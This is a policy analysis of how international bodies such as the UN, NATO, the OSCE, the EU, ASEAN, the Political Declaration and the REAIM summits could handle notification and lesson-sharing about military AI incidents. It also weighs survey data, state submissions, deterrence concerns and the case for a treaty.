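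The cyber directory launched nine years after it was proposed in 2015. A military AI directory could be quicker if states built on the existing one, though the consensus rule could delay each change. Small delegations are also short of time. For example, the Global Mechanism's expert groups in New York and the BWC working group in Geneva are both due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

The UN is therefore a good place for the directory, the blank form, the collection of published policies and the training. Urgent warnings should go straight from one military duty desk to another, since sending them through a UN official would only add delay. Detailed findings about a fault should also stay in direct channels between states that trust each other or operate the same system, because people in more than a hundred governments may read a record on a UN platform.

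The UN's role in fact-finding would depend on which states were involved. The great powers would probably insist on a joint inquiry of their own or refuse one altogether, and the UN could not compel them. For other states, the Secretary-General could keep a list of engineers and investigators ready to travel, so that two governments that wanted an inquiry would not spend the first month choosing who should run it.

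## What can alliances, regional bodies and summits do?

Alliances are well placed to exchange detailed lessons about AI failures, because their members already share secrets and often operate the same systems. They can do much less to calm a crisis with a rival, because rivals are not members. Some regional bodies include rivals and have procedures for explaining military incidents, but governments can ignore those procedures. Voluntary coalitions have spread useful wording on testing and unintended behaviour to dozens of countries, though support for these coalitions has fallen since 2024.

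### How the bodies compare

| Body | Membership | Legal authority over military AI | Access to secrets | Rivals inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 32 allies | Can direct its own staff; allies choose whether to use its AI guidance | High | None of its main adversaries |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 57 states | Political commitments, by consensus | Low | Russia, Ukraine, the United States and nearly all of Europe |
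| European Union | 27 states | Conditions on defence funding; its AI law is civilian | Moderate | None |
| ASEAN Regional Forum | 26 countries and the EU | None | Low | The United States and China, India and Pakistan, the two Koreas |
| African Union | 55 states | Mostly political | Low | Neighbours such as Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo |
| Political Declaration on military AI | 58 endorsing states | None | None of its own | Neither China nor Russia has endorsed it |
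| REAIM summits | About 80 delegations in 2026 | None | None | The United States and China can attend; the organisers have not invited Russia |

Governments share secrets mainly with countries they do not expect to fight, so the bodies with the best access to secrets include the fewest rivals. A state that wants both to learn from incidents and to explain them to its adversaries will therefore need to work through more than one body.

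### NATO's principles and review board

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under "reliability", allies must give each AI application a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life. Under "governability", people must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behaviour". The principles cover stopping a faulty system but not reporting the fault, so an ally could ground a drone with defective navigation software, tell no one and still comply.

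In October 2022 defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each ally nominates one member, who can come from government, a university, a company or civil society. According to NATO, the people who run the alliance's own AI projects are to assess periodically whether those projects follow the principles. The board shares good practice with the allies, who decide whether to use it. Its work must not create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

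The board's main product was to be a certification standard for responsible AI. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it would cover the process for developing a system, not how often the system makes mistakes. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of 2023 as the deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, last revised on 30 November 2026, records the start of this work but not its completion. The standard is now almost three years late, unless NATO finished it without announcing it.

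NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024, but Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) found few details in the public summary. In that summary, NATO promises assessment templates, an alliance-wide system for testing AI, and a platform where allies can exchange information and good practice. The summary does not mention incident reporting. NATO has made some practical progress on testing, and a NATO range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began its first test campaign in March 2026.

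Under a 2025 plan, allies aim to bring new technology into service within 24 months, and they want five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. Newer systems and less experienced crews will presumably cause more incidents, which makes the lack of a published reporting procedure more serious.

NATO would suit such a procedure because allies already have rules for protecting one another's secrets, so they can exchange information that other states can't. In the earlier example of the patrol vessel that mistook a fishing boat for an attack craft, allies could receive the software version, the sensor logs and the steps to reproduce the error. Their test centres could then run the same case on other vessels.

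Allies also use some of the same decision-support software. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists Maven among the systems NATO has deployed. After the Minab school strike, the United States changed its version to flag inconsistent intelligence. Officers at a NATO headquarters would have good reason to ask what prompted each change and whether their version has it.

American policy may make this exchange harder. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that the second Trump administration, in its competition with China, has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. European governments can no longer assume that AI-enabled weapons they buy from the United States will continue to comply with the shared principles. They would be safer with contracts that require the supplier to report defects.

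### The Vienna Document

The OSCE's Vienna Document of 2011 has a chapter on risk reduction. Under it, a state can request an explanation if it is worried about unusual, unscheduled activity by another state's forces outside their normal peacetime locations. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for a meeting with the other state or with all participating states. The chapter also encourages governments to invite foreign observers to see that an activity is harmless.

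The procedure for "hazardous incidents of a military nature", in paragraph 17, comes closest to what military AI needs. Each state designates a point of contact. After an incident, the state whose forces were involved should quickly give the others the information it has. An affected state can ask for clarification and should get a prompt answer. Governments can discuss the incident later at the OSCE's Forum for Security Co-operation, or at their annual meeting to review how the document is working.

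This procedure applies to an incident whatever its cause, so it could cover a drone whose software failed as well as a pilot who misread a map. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, takes the stricter view that the document does not cover military AI unless states update it, but agrees that states could use this mechanism for AI incidents. The mechanism's weakness is that "prompt" has no fixed meaning, and the stray drone in the earlier example could reach a town long before most foreign ministries would consider a reply late.

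Miotto mainly argues that states should concentrate on military hardware and leave the software alone. No army will let a rival inspect its code, and experts are unsure how to verify an AI model even with full access. But if a surveillance drone with AI navigation appears at the border, the neighbour may care more about why it is there than about how well it navigates. The government that sent the drone could explain its purpose without revealing anything about the model.

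He therefore proposes that states voluntarily include AI in several exchanges that the document already provides for. They could describe their plans and budgets for military AI, and discuss new doctrines at the OSCE's seminars for senior officers. When they deploy a major new weapon that uses AI, they could demonstrate it to the other participating states, as the document requires for new types of major equipment. Demonstrating an armoured vehicle that plans its own route would show what the vehicle does without disclosing its training data.

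OSCE states set a precedent in cyber security when they agreed 16 voluntary confidence-building measures between 2013 and 2016, including the reporting of vulnerabilities. They agreed the last of these two years after Russia annexed Crimea, so rivals can extend confidence-building to a new technology while relations are bad, though relations are now much worse.

Miotto also suggests using the OSCE Communications Network, which carries messages under the Vienna Document, to store incident data, including the location and the type of weapon. This proposal would suit notification better than lesson-sharing, because neighbours need the location at once, but a record that 57 governments can read for years should omit it.

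### The test of Russia's conduct

In February 2022 Ukraine used the procedure for unusual activities to ask Russia about the troops it was massing near their border. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia did not answer within 48 hours, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. It invaded on 24 February. The procedure could not stop a government that had decided to attack, but Russia's silence was informative, because a state with no plan to invade would have had good reason to reply.

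Since the invasion, Russia has largely stopped taking part in the document's information exchanges and inspections, so its failure to explain one stray drone would tell other states less than it once did. States were supposed to update the document at least every five years, but Russia blocked attempts to modernise it, and the 2011 text remains in force. Miotto concedes that an update is unlikely soon.

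His proposal is therefore weakest between Russia and its neighbours, where Europe needs it most. When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus rather than Russia gave the warning. Paragraph 17 would be easier to revive than the rest of the document because it requires no inspections or data on troop numbers, and Russia could use it to prevent retaliation for a genuine mistake. Two states outside Europe could also copy its few sentences into their own agreement.

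### Lessons from the European Union

The EU has no binding law on the use of AI in armed conflict (Finabel, 2026). *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) argues that states can still learn from how the EU regulated civilian AI. The paper recommends that they turn broad principles into specific duties, organise their talks around risks, formally involve companies and technical experts, and create a body to oversee the results.

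The advice on risk is the most useful. The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from banned to minimal risk, and attaches duties to each. Romansky found that none of the international initiatives on military AI did anything similar. States could rank military AI systems by how easily a foreign government might misread a failure. An armed drone near a disputed border would be in the top tier, and the state operating it would have to give notice of a failure within minutes. Software that schedules aircraft maintenance would be in a lower tier, and states could report its failures at an annual exchange of lessons.

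The proposed oversight body is less realistic if it has to audit armed forces. Romansky accepts that the body probably could not penalise anyone and that a source of expertise is more likely to come first, perhaps with UNIDIR's help. Such a source would be worthwhile but much weaker than the EU's civilian system, in which regulators can fine companies.

A broader objection is that the AI Act is a poor model for agreements between rivals. Romansky describes the years of negotiation as a confidence-building measure because they made the participants' intentions clearer. But the 27 governments already shared a parliament and a court, and they left military AI out of the Act. Their success shows that friendly states with different interests can agree on rules for AI, which is useful for talks among allies but is little help in predicting how talks with Russia would go.

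The EU has more influence over military AI through its funding than through its law. The European Defence Fund supports research projects on autonomous weapons only if they provide for meaningful human control. The EU could also require funded projects to keep logs in a common format and share safety findings with the other governments that buy the resulting systems.

Any such format should match NATO's, since most EU members belong to both organisations. According to the German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation*, the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) refers to NATO's principles, which is a start. However, Spatafora (2026), in *The Union, the Star and the Eagle*, finds that the two organisations cooperate mostly at staff level and are limited by their different memberships. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns of "unmanaged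 decoupling" between their AI systems. For incident data, this could mean that a fault recorded in one organisation's format never reaches a force that uses the other's.

### Asia and Africa

In Asia, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has the advantage of bringing rivals together. Its defence ministers issued a joint statement on cooperation over military AI in February 2025, and they meet regularly with counterparts from the United States, China, Russia and India. The ASEAN Regional Forum has more members and has worked on confidence-building since the 1990s. Neither the ministers' meetings nor the Forum has a procedure for AI incidents, but ASEAN's defence ministries have a direct communications link and could also use it to discuss uncrewed systems without negotiating a new agreement.

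African governments have mostly focused on autonomous weapons. In April 2024, the 15 members of the West African bloc ECOWAS called for binding rules on these weapons, as Caribbean states had done in 2023. Such statements do not help a government manage an immediate incident, such as its drone crossing a border.

One case shows why Africa needs a procedure for that too. On the night of 31 March 2025, Algeria shot down a Malian military drone near their border. Algeria said the drone had entered its airspace, and Mali denied it. Mali and two allies withdrew their ambassadors, and Algeria and Mali closed their airspace to each other. There is no evidence that AI was involved, but a stray autonomous drone could cause the same kind of dispute. A regional body could have compared the radar tracks with the wreckage. But the African Union was in a weak position to do so because it had suspended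 Mali after a coup in 2021. Mali had also left ECOWAS two months before the incident.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. The declaration calls on endorsing states to define what each military AI system is for and to test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or receives continual updates, they should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded. These checks would cover small updates that can escape senior review under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

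The declaration calls for safeguards similar to NATO's against unintended behaviour. States should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also train operators to understand a system's limits, and senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses. The declaration does not call on states to notify anyone of a failure.

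The endorsing states held their first plenary meeting near Washington in March 2024 and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. The assurance group was the most relevant to incidents because it dealt with testing. Its members could have compared how they tested updated models or agreed on what to record when a system failed.

But the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security. The endorsements still stand, and a state can follow the text without American leadership. However, the coalition has lost the government that convened it and had the most experience with the systems under discussion. Canada or a European state could restart the working groups, though the groups would have less to compare without American test data.

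### REAIM's three summits

The Netherlands started the REAIM summits to bring companies and researchers into talks that had mostly been between diplomats.

| Summit | Outcome document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 64 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

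The Call to Action encouraged states to exchange lessons on reducing risks. Pathways to Action more specifically recommends that governments assess risks before they deploy a system and document decisions so that they can later establish who was responsible. Investigators would need these records after any incident. Ermert also reports hope at the summit that states might agree on a database of military AI incidents. No agreement followed, and the participants would still have had to decide who would run the database and what it would contain.

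The fall from 64 to 35 is large, even if the earlier totals include states that signed after the summits. The American withdrawal explains only one of the lost endorsements. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 document, and Russia was never invited. Some governments may have followed the United States, while others may have found the new recommendations too specific. About 80 governments still sent delegations, so endorsements are an imperfect measure of interest.

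The great powers' caution is easier to explain. ICDS describes American policy as favouring speed and rejecting regulatory constraints, and China is as wary of limits on its forces here as it is at the UN. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as a UN role in AI, so American officials might attend a technical session even if they sign nothing.

Kenya will host the next summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Just Security suggests that the summit could give countries in the global south better access to the companies that develop military AI. That access could be more useful for dealing with incidents than another declaration. A government that imports drones could ask the manufacturer whether it reports defects to every customer, and several buyers could demand the same contract clause requiring it to do so.

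### Do small groups build practice or harden blocs?

The argument for small groups is that a few willing states can work out a practice that others adopt later. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) describes how a few governments propose a norm, others follow once enough important states have accepted it, and the norm eventually becomes routine. A norm spreads more easily if it suits states' interests and values, if others can check compliance, and if violations have consequences.

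The wording on unintended behaviour has already spread in this way. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the principle that people should be able to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. NATO's 30 allies accepted nearly the same words in 2021, and the Political Declaration extended them to 58 states. The Pentagon also tried to export working tools, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reported plans to adapt its online checklist for allies.

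It is much less clear that practice has spread along with the wording. Outsiders cannot easily check whether an army can deactivate its drones, and Sweijs and Romansky warn that states sometimes endorse norms for the sake of their reputation without changing their behaviour. They also note the criticism that neither REAIM's first document nor the Political Declaration defined "responsible" AI. China and Russia, the states that matter most in a crisis, have not endorsed the Political Declaration.

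Critics reply that small groups can make this worse. Romansky, who coordinates a commission linked to REAIM, acknowledges that global views may fracture as states find it easier to work with like-minded partners. Romansky's examples are the AUKUS pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and the partnerships between China and Russia. If each bloc defines an incident differently, they will find each other's messages harder to understand. Rivals may also reject a sensible procedure because of who wrote it, as Russia's hostility to REAIM suggests.

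The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports both sides. Romansky cites it as proof that smaller states can lead, since Canada, Norway, Austria and South Africa pushed it through despite resistance from major military powers. But Russia never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have recently left because they feared a Russian attack and wanted to be able to use mines to defend themselves.

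An incident procedure is less vulnerable to this problem than a weapons ban. When Poland banned mines, it gave up a means of defence that Russia kept. If Poland and Germany share lessons about a faulty drone, both become safer even if Russia shares nothing. The case for small groups is therefore strong for sharing lessons but weak for notification between enemies, because if only allies have adopted the procedure, the enemy officer deciding whether to shoot won't be notified.

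A small group can still make notification easier by writing a form that outsiders could use. The form should be short, unclassified, available in Russian and Chinese, and free of references to NATO or "responsible" AI. Allies could test it in their own exercises and then offer it through the OSCE or the ASEAN Regional Forum, where a rival could propose changes before deciding whether to adopt it.

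## Which measures would states accept?

Governments most readily accept measures that reveal little and commit them to little, such as writing a national AI strategy or sharing advice on testing. They also seem willing to let their officers discuss situations that could escalate. There is hardly any evidence on whether they would notify rivals of incidents or share incident data. UNIDIR's survey of possible measures included neither, and almost no government raised them when the UN Secretary-General invited views on military AI.

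### UNIDIR's survey

In late May 2024 UNIDIR invited delegates from selected countries to a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. They came from all the UN's regional groups, but Puscas does not name the countries or give the number of respondents. UNIDIR showed them ten possible measures, some with two ways of carrying them out, and they scored each of the resulting 16 options for "acceptability" and "impact" from 1 (none) to 4 (high). "Acceptability" meant political acceptance and feasibility, and "impact" meant the good the option was likely to do.

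| Option | Acceptability | Impact | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree principles and limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 | +0.4 |
| Set up a new international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 | +0.3 |
| Publish an outline of how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 | +0.3 |
| Hold expert exchanges on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| Write a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 | +0.2 |
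| Create a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 | +0.2 |
| Hold military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
| Hold military talks on uses other than weapons | 3.3 | 3.4 | +0.1 |
| Pay for training in legal reviews | 3.3 | 3.4 | +0.1 |
| Strengthen national controls on proliferation | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Hold international expert meetings on proliferation | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
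| Publish good practice and lessons on testing | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Support unofficial exchanges between scientists | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.3 |
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 | −0.4 |
| Share good practice on writing strategies | 3.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| Fund civilian safety research at home | 3.3 | 2.8 | −0.5 |

Delegates expected agreed limits on high-risk uses to do the most good, but found many other options more acceptable. Puscas suggests that the political commitment implied by such limits put some delegates off. Delegates also saw a new safety mechanism and openness about legal reviews as useful but harder to accept. National strategies and civilian research were easy to accept but less useful for building confidence abroad.

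Only two options scored at least 3.4 on both scales: international meetings on proliferation, and military talks on scenarios that could escalate. The military talks are more relevant to incidents because officers could use them to work through what each side would do if an armed drone strayed across a border.

The list had no option for notification or points of contact. It mentioned incident reporting only as something scientists might discuss in unofficial exchanges. Delegates raised it themselves in the workshop discussion, so the missing score doesn't show a lack of interest.

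Puscas describes the results as illustrative, and the numbers do not support much more than that. If 20 delegates answered, six of them could create a difference of 0.3 by each moving one point, so the order of the middle rows means little. The 1.2-point gap in acceptability between national strategies and a UN expert group is harder to dismiss. Every answer counted equally, so an average of 3.4 could include a refusal by the country whose participation matters most. The delegates were also only giving opinions at a workshop, and it is harder to get a defence ministry to agree to a measure.

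Later events fit the top of the ranking better than the bottom. Many governments have since written or started national AI strategies, as the delegates' scores would suggest. But the UN expert group came last, and in October 2026 a large majority in the First Committee voted for a "structured dialogue" on military AI. The dialogue has a broader subject than the expert group and may never negotiate a CBM. Still, governments have become more willing to start a new process than the survey implied. Some of the earlier reluctance was probably about workload, as one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions".

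### What 31 governments told the Secretary-General

The Secretary-General's 2025 report reproduces submissions from 31 states and the European Union. The counts below come from a single reading of the 31 national texts. A state counts as supporting a measure if it asks governments to take that measure together, or says it is already doing so with others. General praise for cooperation and steps that a state takes alone do not count. No second reader checked the coding, and different decisions on close cases could change some totals.

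| Measure | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports or data | 0 | None |
| Points of contact or new communication channels | 1 | United Kingdom |
| Sharing good practice | 12 | Austria, Chile, Egypt, France, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Common standards | 5 | Argentina, Austria, Germany, India, Serbia |

Britain made the clearest link to incidents, writing that accidents and escalation caused by AI "will require new protocols and de-escalation mechanisms". It listed new communication channels among the measures to discuss, but did not propose a directory or name an office that would answer.

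Many states support sharing good practice, though often in vague terms, and there are no objections to it in the submissions. Chile, Japan and South Korea also want states to exchange "lessons learned", which could include lessons from failures, though none of them says so. Russia is a borderline case. It supports exchanging information on how states carry out the principles on autonomous weapons agreed in 2019, and calls this a way of building confidence. Norway favours sharing information in general and encourages states to publish their military AI policies.

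The five states that support common standards mean different things by them. Germany focuses on standardisation among NATO allies, the EU and partners, so that their forces can work together. Serbia wants the UN to establish protocols for testing and evaluation. India calls for global standards on AI as a whole. These positions are compatible, but none is yet specific enough for an engineer to write a test from it.

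Pakistan came closest to proposing a shared record. It suggested that the Secretary-General keep a catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on information states volunteer, and that a UN register might follow. France described a domestic practice of identifying and characterising errors found in testing or use, and making operators aware that their feedback matters. Incident sharing would need this practice, but France did not offer to share the errors.

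The zero for incident sharing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the UN asked governments about the opportunities and challenges of military AI, not about particular measures. Several described the problem that incident sharing would address. Mexico warned that technical failures can escalate a conflict, and Pakistan warned that a malfunctioning early-warning system could start one. These governments may not have thought of incident sharing, or they may have chosen not to mention it.

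The sample is also lopsided. Fifteen of the 31 states are European, Egypt is the only African one, and the United States is missing. China took part and called for a testing and assessment system, but did not mention incidents between armed forces.

### Five regions and the concerns of buyers

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands organised five regional consultations between May and December 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. The consultations help fill the gaps in the UN submissions, especially for Africa. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises them for UNIDIR, which ran the discussions. It reports what "a number of participants" thought but does not count opinions, so it shows what worries governments better than it shows how many share each worry. South Korea and Spain, which have both hosted REAIM summits, paid for the study.

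**Latin American and Caribbean** participants wanted international talks to concentrate on risks. Some objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity". Several said their region had no conflicts between states and that their armed forces mainly did work such as disaster relief and building infrastructure. A military hotline would be less useful to them than help managing AI safely at home.

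African participants were especially concerned about armed groups acquiring AI. Participants in several regions thought that conflicts within states threatened their security more than wars between states did. This makes notification harder to promote, because it addresses the danger of war between states, which many governments do not put first. It also affects lesson-sharing, because a government fighting insurgents would want to know who else could read a report about a weakness in its drones.

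At the consultation Pakistan hosted for West Asia and the Middle East, several states expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons. Participants described a lack of mutual trust in South Asia and feared that AI could speed up escalation from a conventional to a nuclear conflict. Notifications would be most valuable in South Asia, but they would also be hardest to believe there because states don't trust each other.

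European and North American participants described pressure to develop and produce AI systems quickly, partly because of the war in Ukraine. Governments rearming quickly will probably have more faults and be less willing to report them. Asia-Pacific states could build on the ASEAN defence ministers' joint statement, in which members promised to share lessons.

Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad rather than build it. They worried that a foreign system's training data would not reflect local conditions, and that they would depend on a supplier whose product they did not fully understand. They wanted suppliers to pass on knowledge at the time of sale and afterwards. Participants also pointed out that opaque systems make incidents harder to investigate.

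A buyer in this position can tell its neighbour that a drone has strayed, because that requires only a radio link and a duty officer. It may be unable to explain why, since the manufacturer owns the logs and the model. An agreement that required every member to share causal findings would therefore require buyers to provide information they do not have. Buyers would gain more if exporting countries promised that their companies would warn all customers of a serious defect. Indonesia's submission to the UN takes a similar approach, making companies responsible for monitoring and communicating the risks of their products.

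Buyers also need trained staff before they can contribute much, and some participants asked who would provide the training now that donors are cutting aid. In the UNIDIR survey, delegates would rather pay for training in legal reviews than publish how their own reviews work.

### The military case against disclosure

A state deters an attack by convincing its enemy that the attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Suppose an enemy would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 60 from a failed one. If it thinks it has a 30% chance of success, it expects to lose 12 and does not attack. If a published incident report raises that estimate to 40%, it expects to gain 4 and may attack. Smaller countries may have more to lose from publishing such reports than larger ones. Finland told the UN that a technological edge can make up for having fewer troops, and a state that relies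 on such an edge will be reluctant to disclose flaws in its technology.

The second part of the argument is that states cannot verify each other's disclosures. An army can replace software overnight, so a true statement may be false within a day. Open societies would tend to report honestly because journalists and legislators might catch them lying, while closed ones could offer false reassurance. Honest states would then end up more exposed and less well informed.

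The yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention carry a similar risk. Puscas warns that a state may declare no major changes despite large advances in its biotechnology industry, or may file wrong information because officials are short of time or do not coordinate. A foreign government that spots the discrepancy may become more suspicious than if it had received no return. Puscas also considers states' unwillingness a bigger obstacle than their lack of capacity, which suggests that training alone will not fix the returns.

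The objection is strong against publishing details of faults but much weaker against the other measures. In the example above, the enemy needs a 37.5% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. If a general warning about a type of software raises its estimate only from 30% to 32%, it would still expect to lose about 9 by attacking. Some governments already disclose this kind of information. Japan's defence ministry published the seven areas where it gives priority to AI, including target detection and command, and Japan regards such transparency as a way of reducing risk.

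Deterrence also fails if an enemy strikes because it thinks war has already begun. A state that notifies its neighbour about a stray drone reduces that danger without describing how the drone works, and the neighbour can check part of the notice on radar.

There is little direct evidence on how much incident reports weaken deterrence. A government near the threshold in the example, whose enemy is looking for a weakness to exploit, has good reason to share only notices and procedures until it has fixed the fault.

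### The case for binding law first

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, the campaign it helped found, want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In their submissions to the Secretary-General, Austria, Egypt, Mexico and Pakistan also supported binding rules on these weapons, and Iran preferred binding agreements on military AI more generally. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and South Korea thought binding instruments were premature.

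Supporters of a treaty have two main reasons to distrust voluntary measures. The first is that a reporting procedure could legitimise acts that perhaps should be illegal, by treating them as administrative matters. If a weapon chooses and kills a civilian without human control, and its owner sends the correct form within the hour, the neighbouring government gets an explanation but the victim's family has no right to one. The Secretary-General called machines with the discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Mexico similarly said that talk of "responsible" use must not amount to tacit acceptance of autonomous military systems.

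The second is **delay**. Diplomats have limited time, and a government that wants no treaty can point to a new hotline as proof that the problem is being handled. By the time everyone agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, armies will have bought the weapons and built their plans around them. Some states seem to take this risk seriously. Puscas thinks supporters of a treaty may have rated the code of conduct lower in the survey because promoting it could undermine their position.

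Britain gave the most direct reply in 2023, when it argued that a treaty could not by itself reduce risks and build confidence, and that states would still need CBMs to put one into practice. For incidents, this is right. A lawful weapon can malfunction, and a ban on certain autonomous weapons would not cover a faulty decision-support system. But this means only that states need both a treaty and CBMs, and Britain may be content with CBMs alone. Pakistan wants both, and says that CBMs draw their meaning from binding rules and cannot replace them.

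Evidence that voluntary measures have delayed a treaty is weak so far. The governmental expert group on autonomous weapons has worked since 2017 without producing a treaty, but by 2024 states had not discussed confidence-building measures for AI there in much detail. Opposition from major military powers under a consensus rule is enough to explain the lack of a treaty. Voluntary measures could start to cause delay if the new UN dialogue takes up the time of the same small delegations.

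Past agreements don't show whether binding law or voluntary measures should come first. The ban on biological weapons came into force in 1975, twelve years before its members began exchanging annual reports. In Europe, voluntary notices of military exercises came first and led to inspections a decade later. El Salvador hopes for something like the European sequence. It wants binding law eventually, but thinks the technology is moving too fast for treaty negotiators. It argues that states should therefore start with responsible behaviour and build legal commitments on it.

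An incident agreement could address much of the concern about legitimacy by stating that sending or receiving a notice does not imply that the weapon was lawful, replace an investigation into civilian deaths, or affect any state's position in treaty talks. A government that wants only to prevent misreadings of incidents would lose nothing by accepting those terms.
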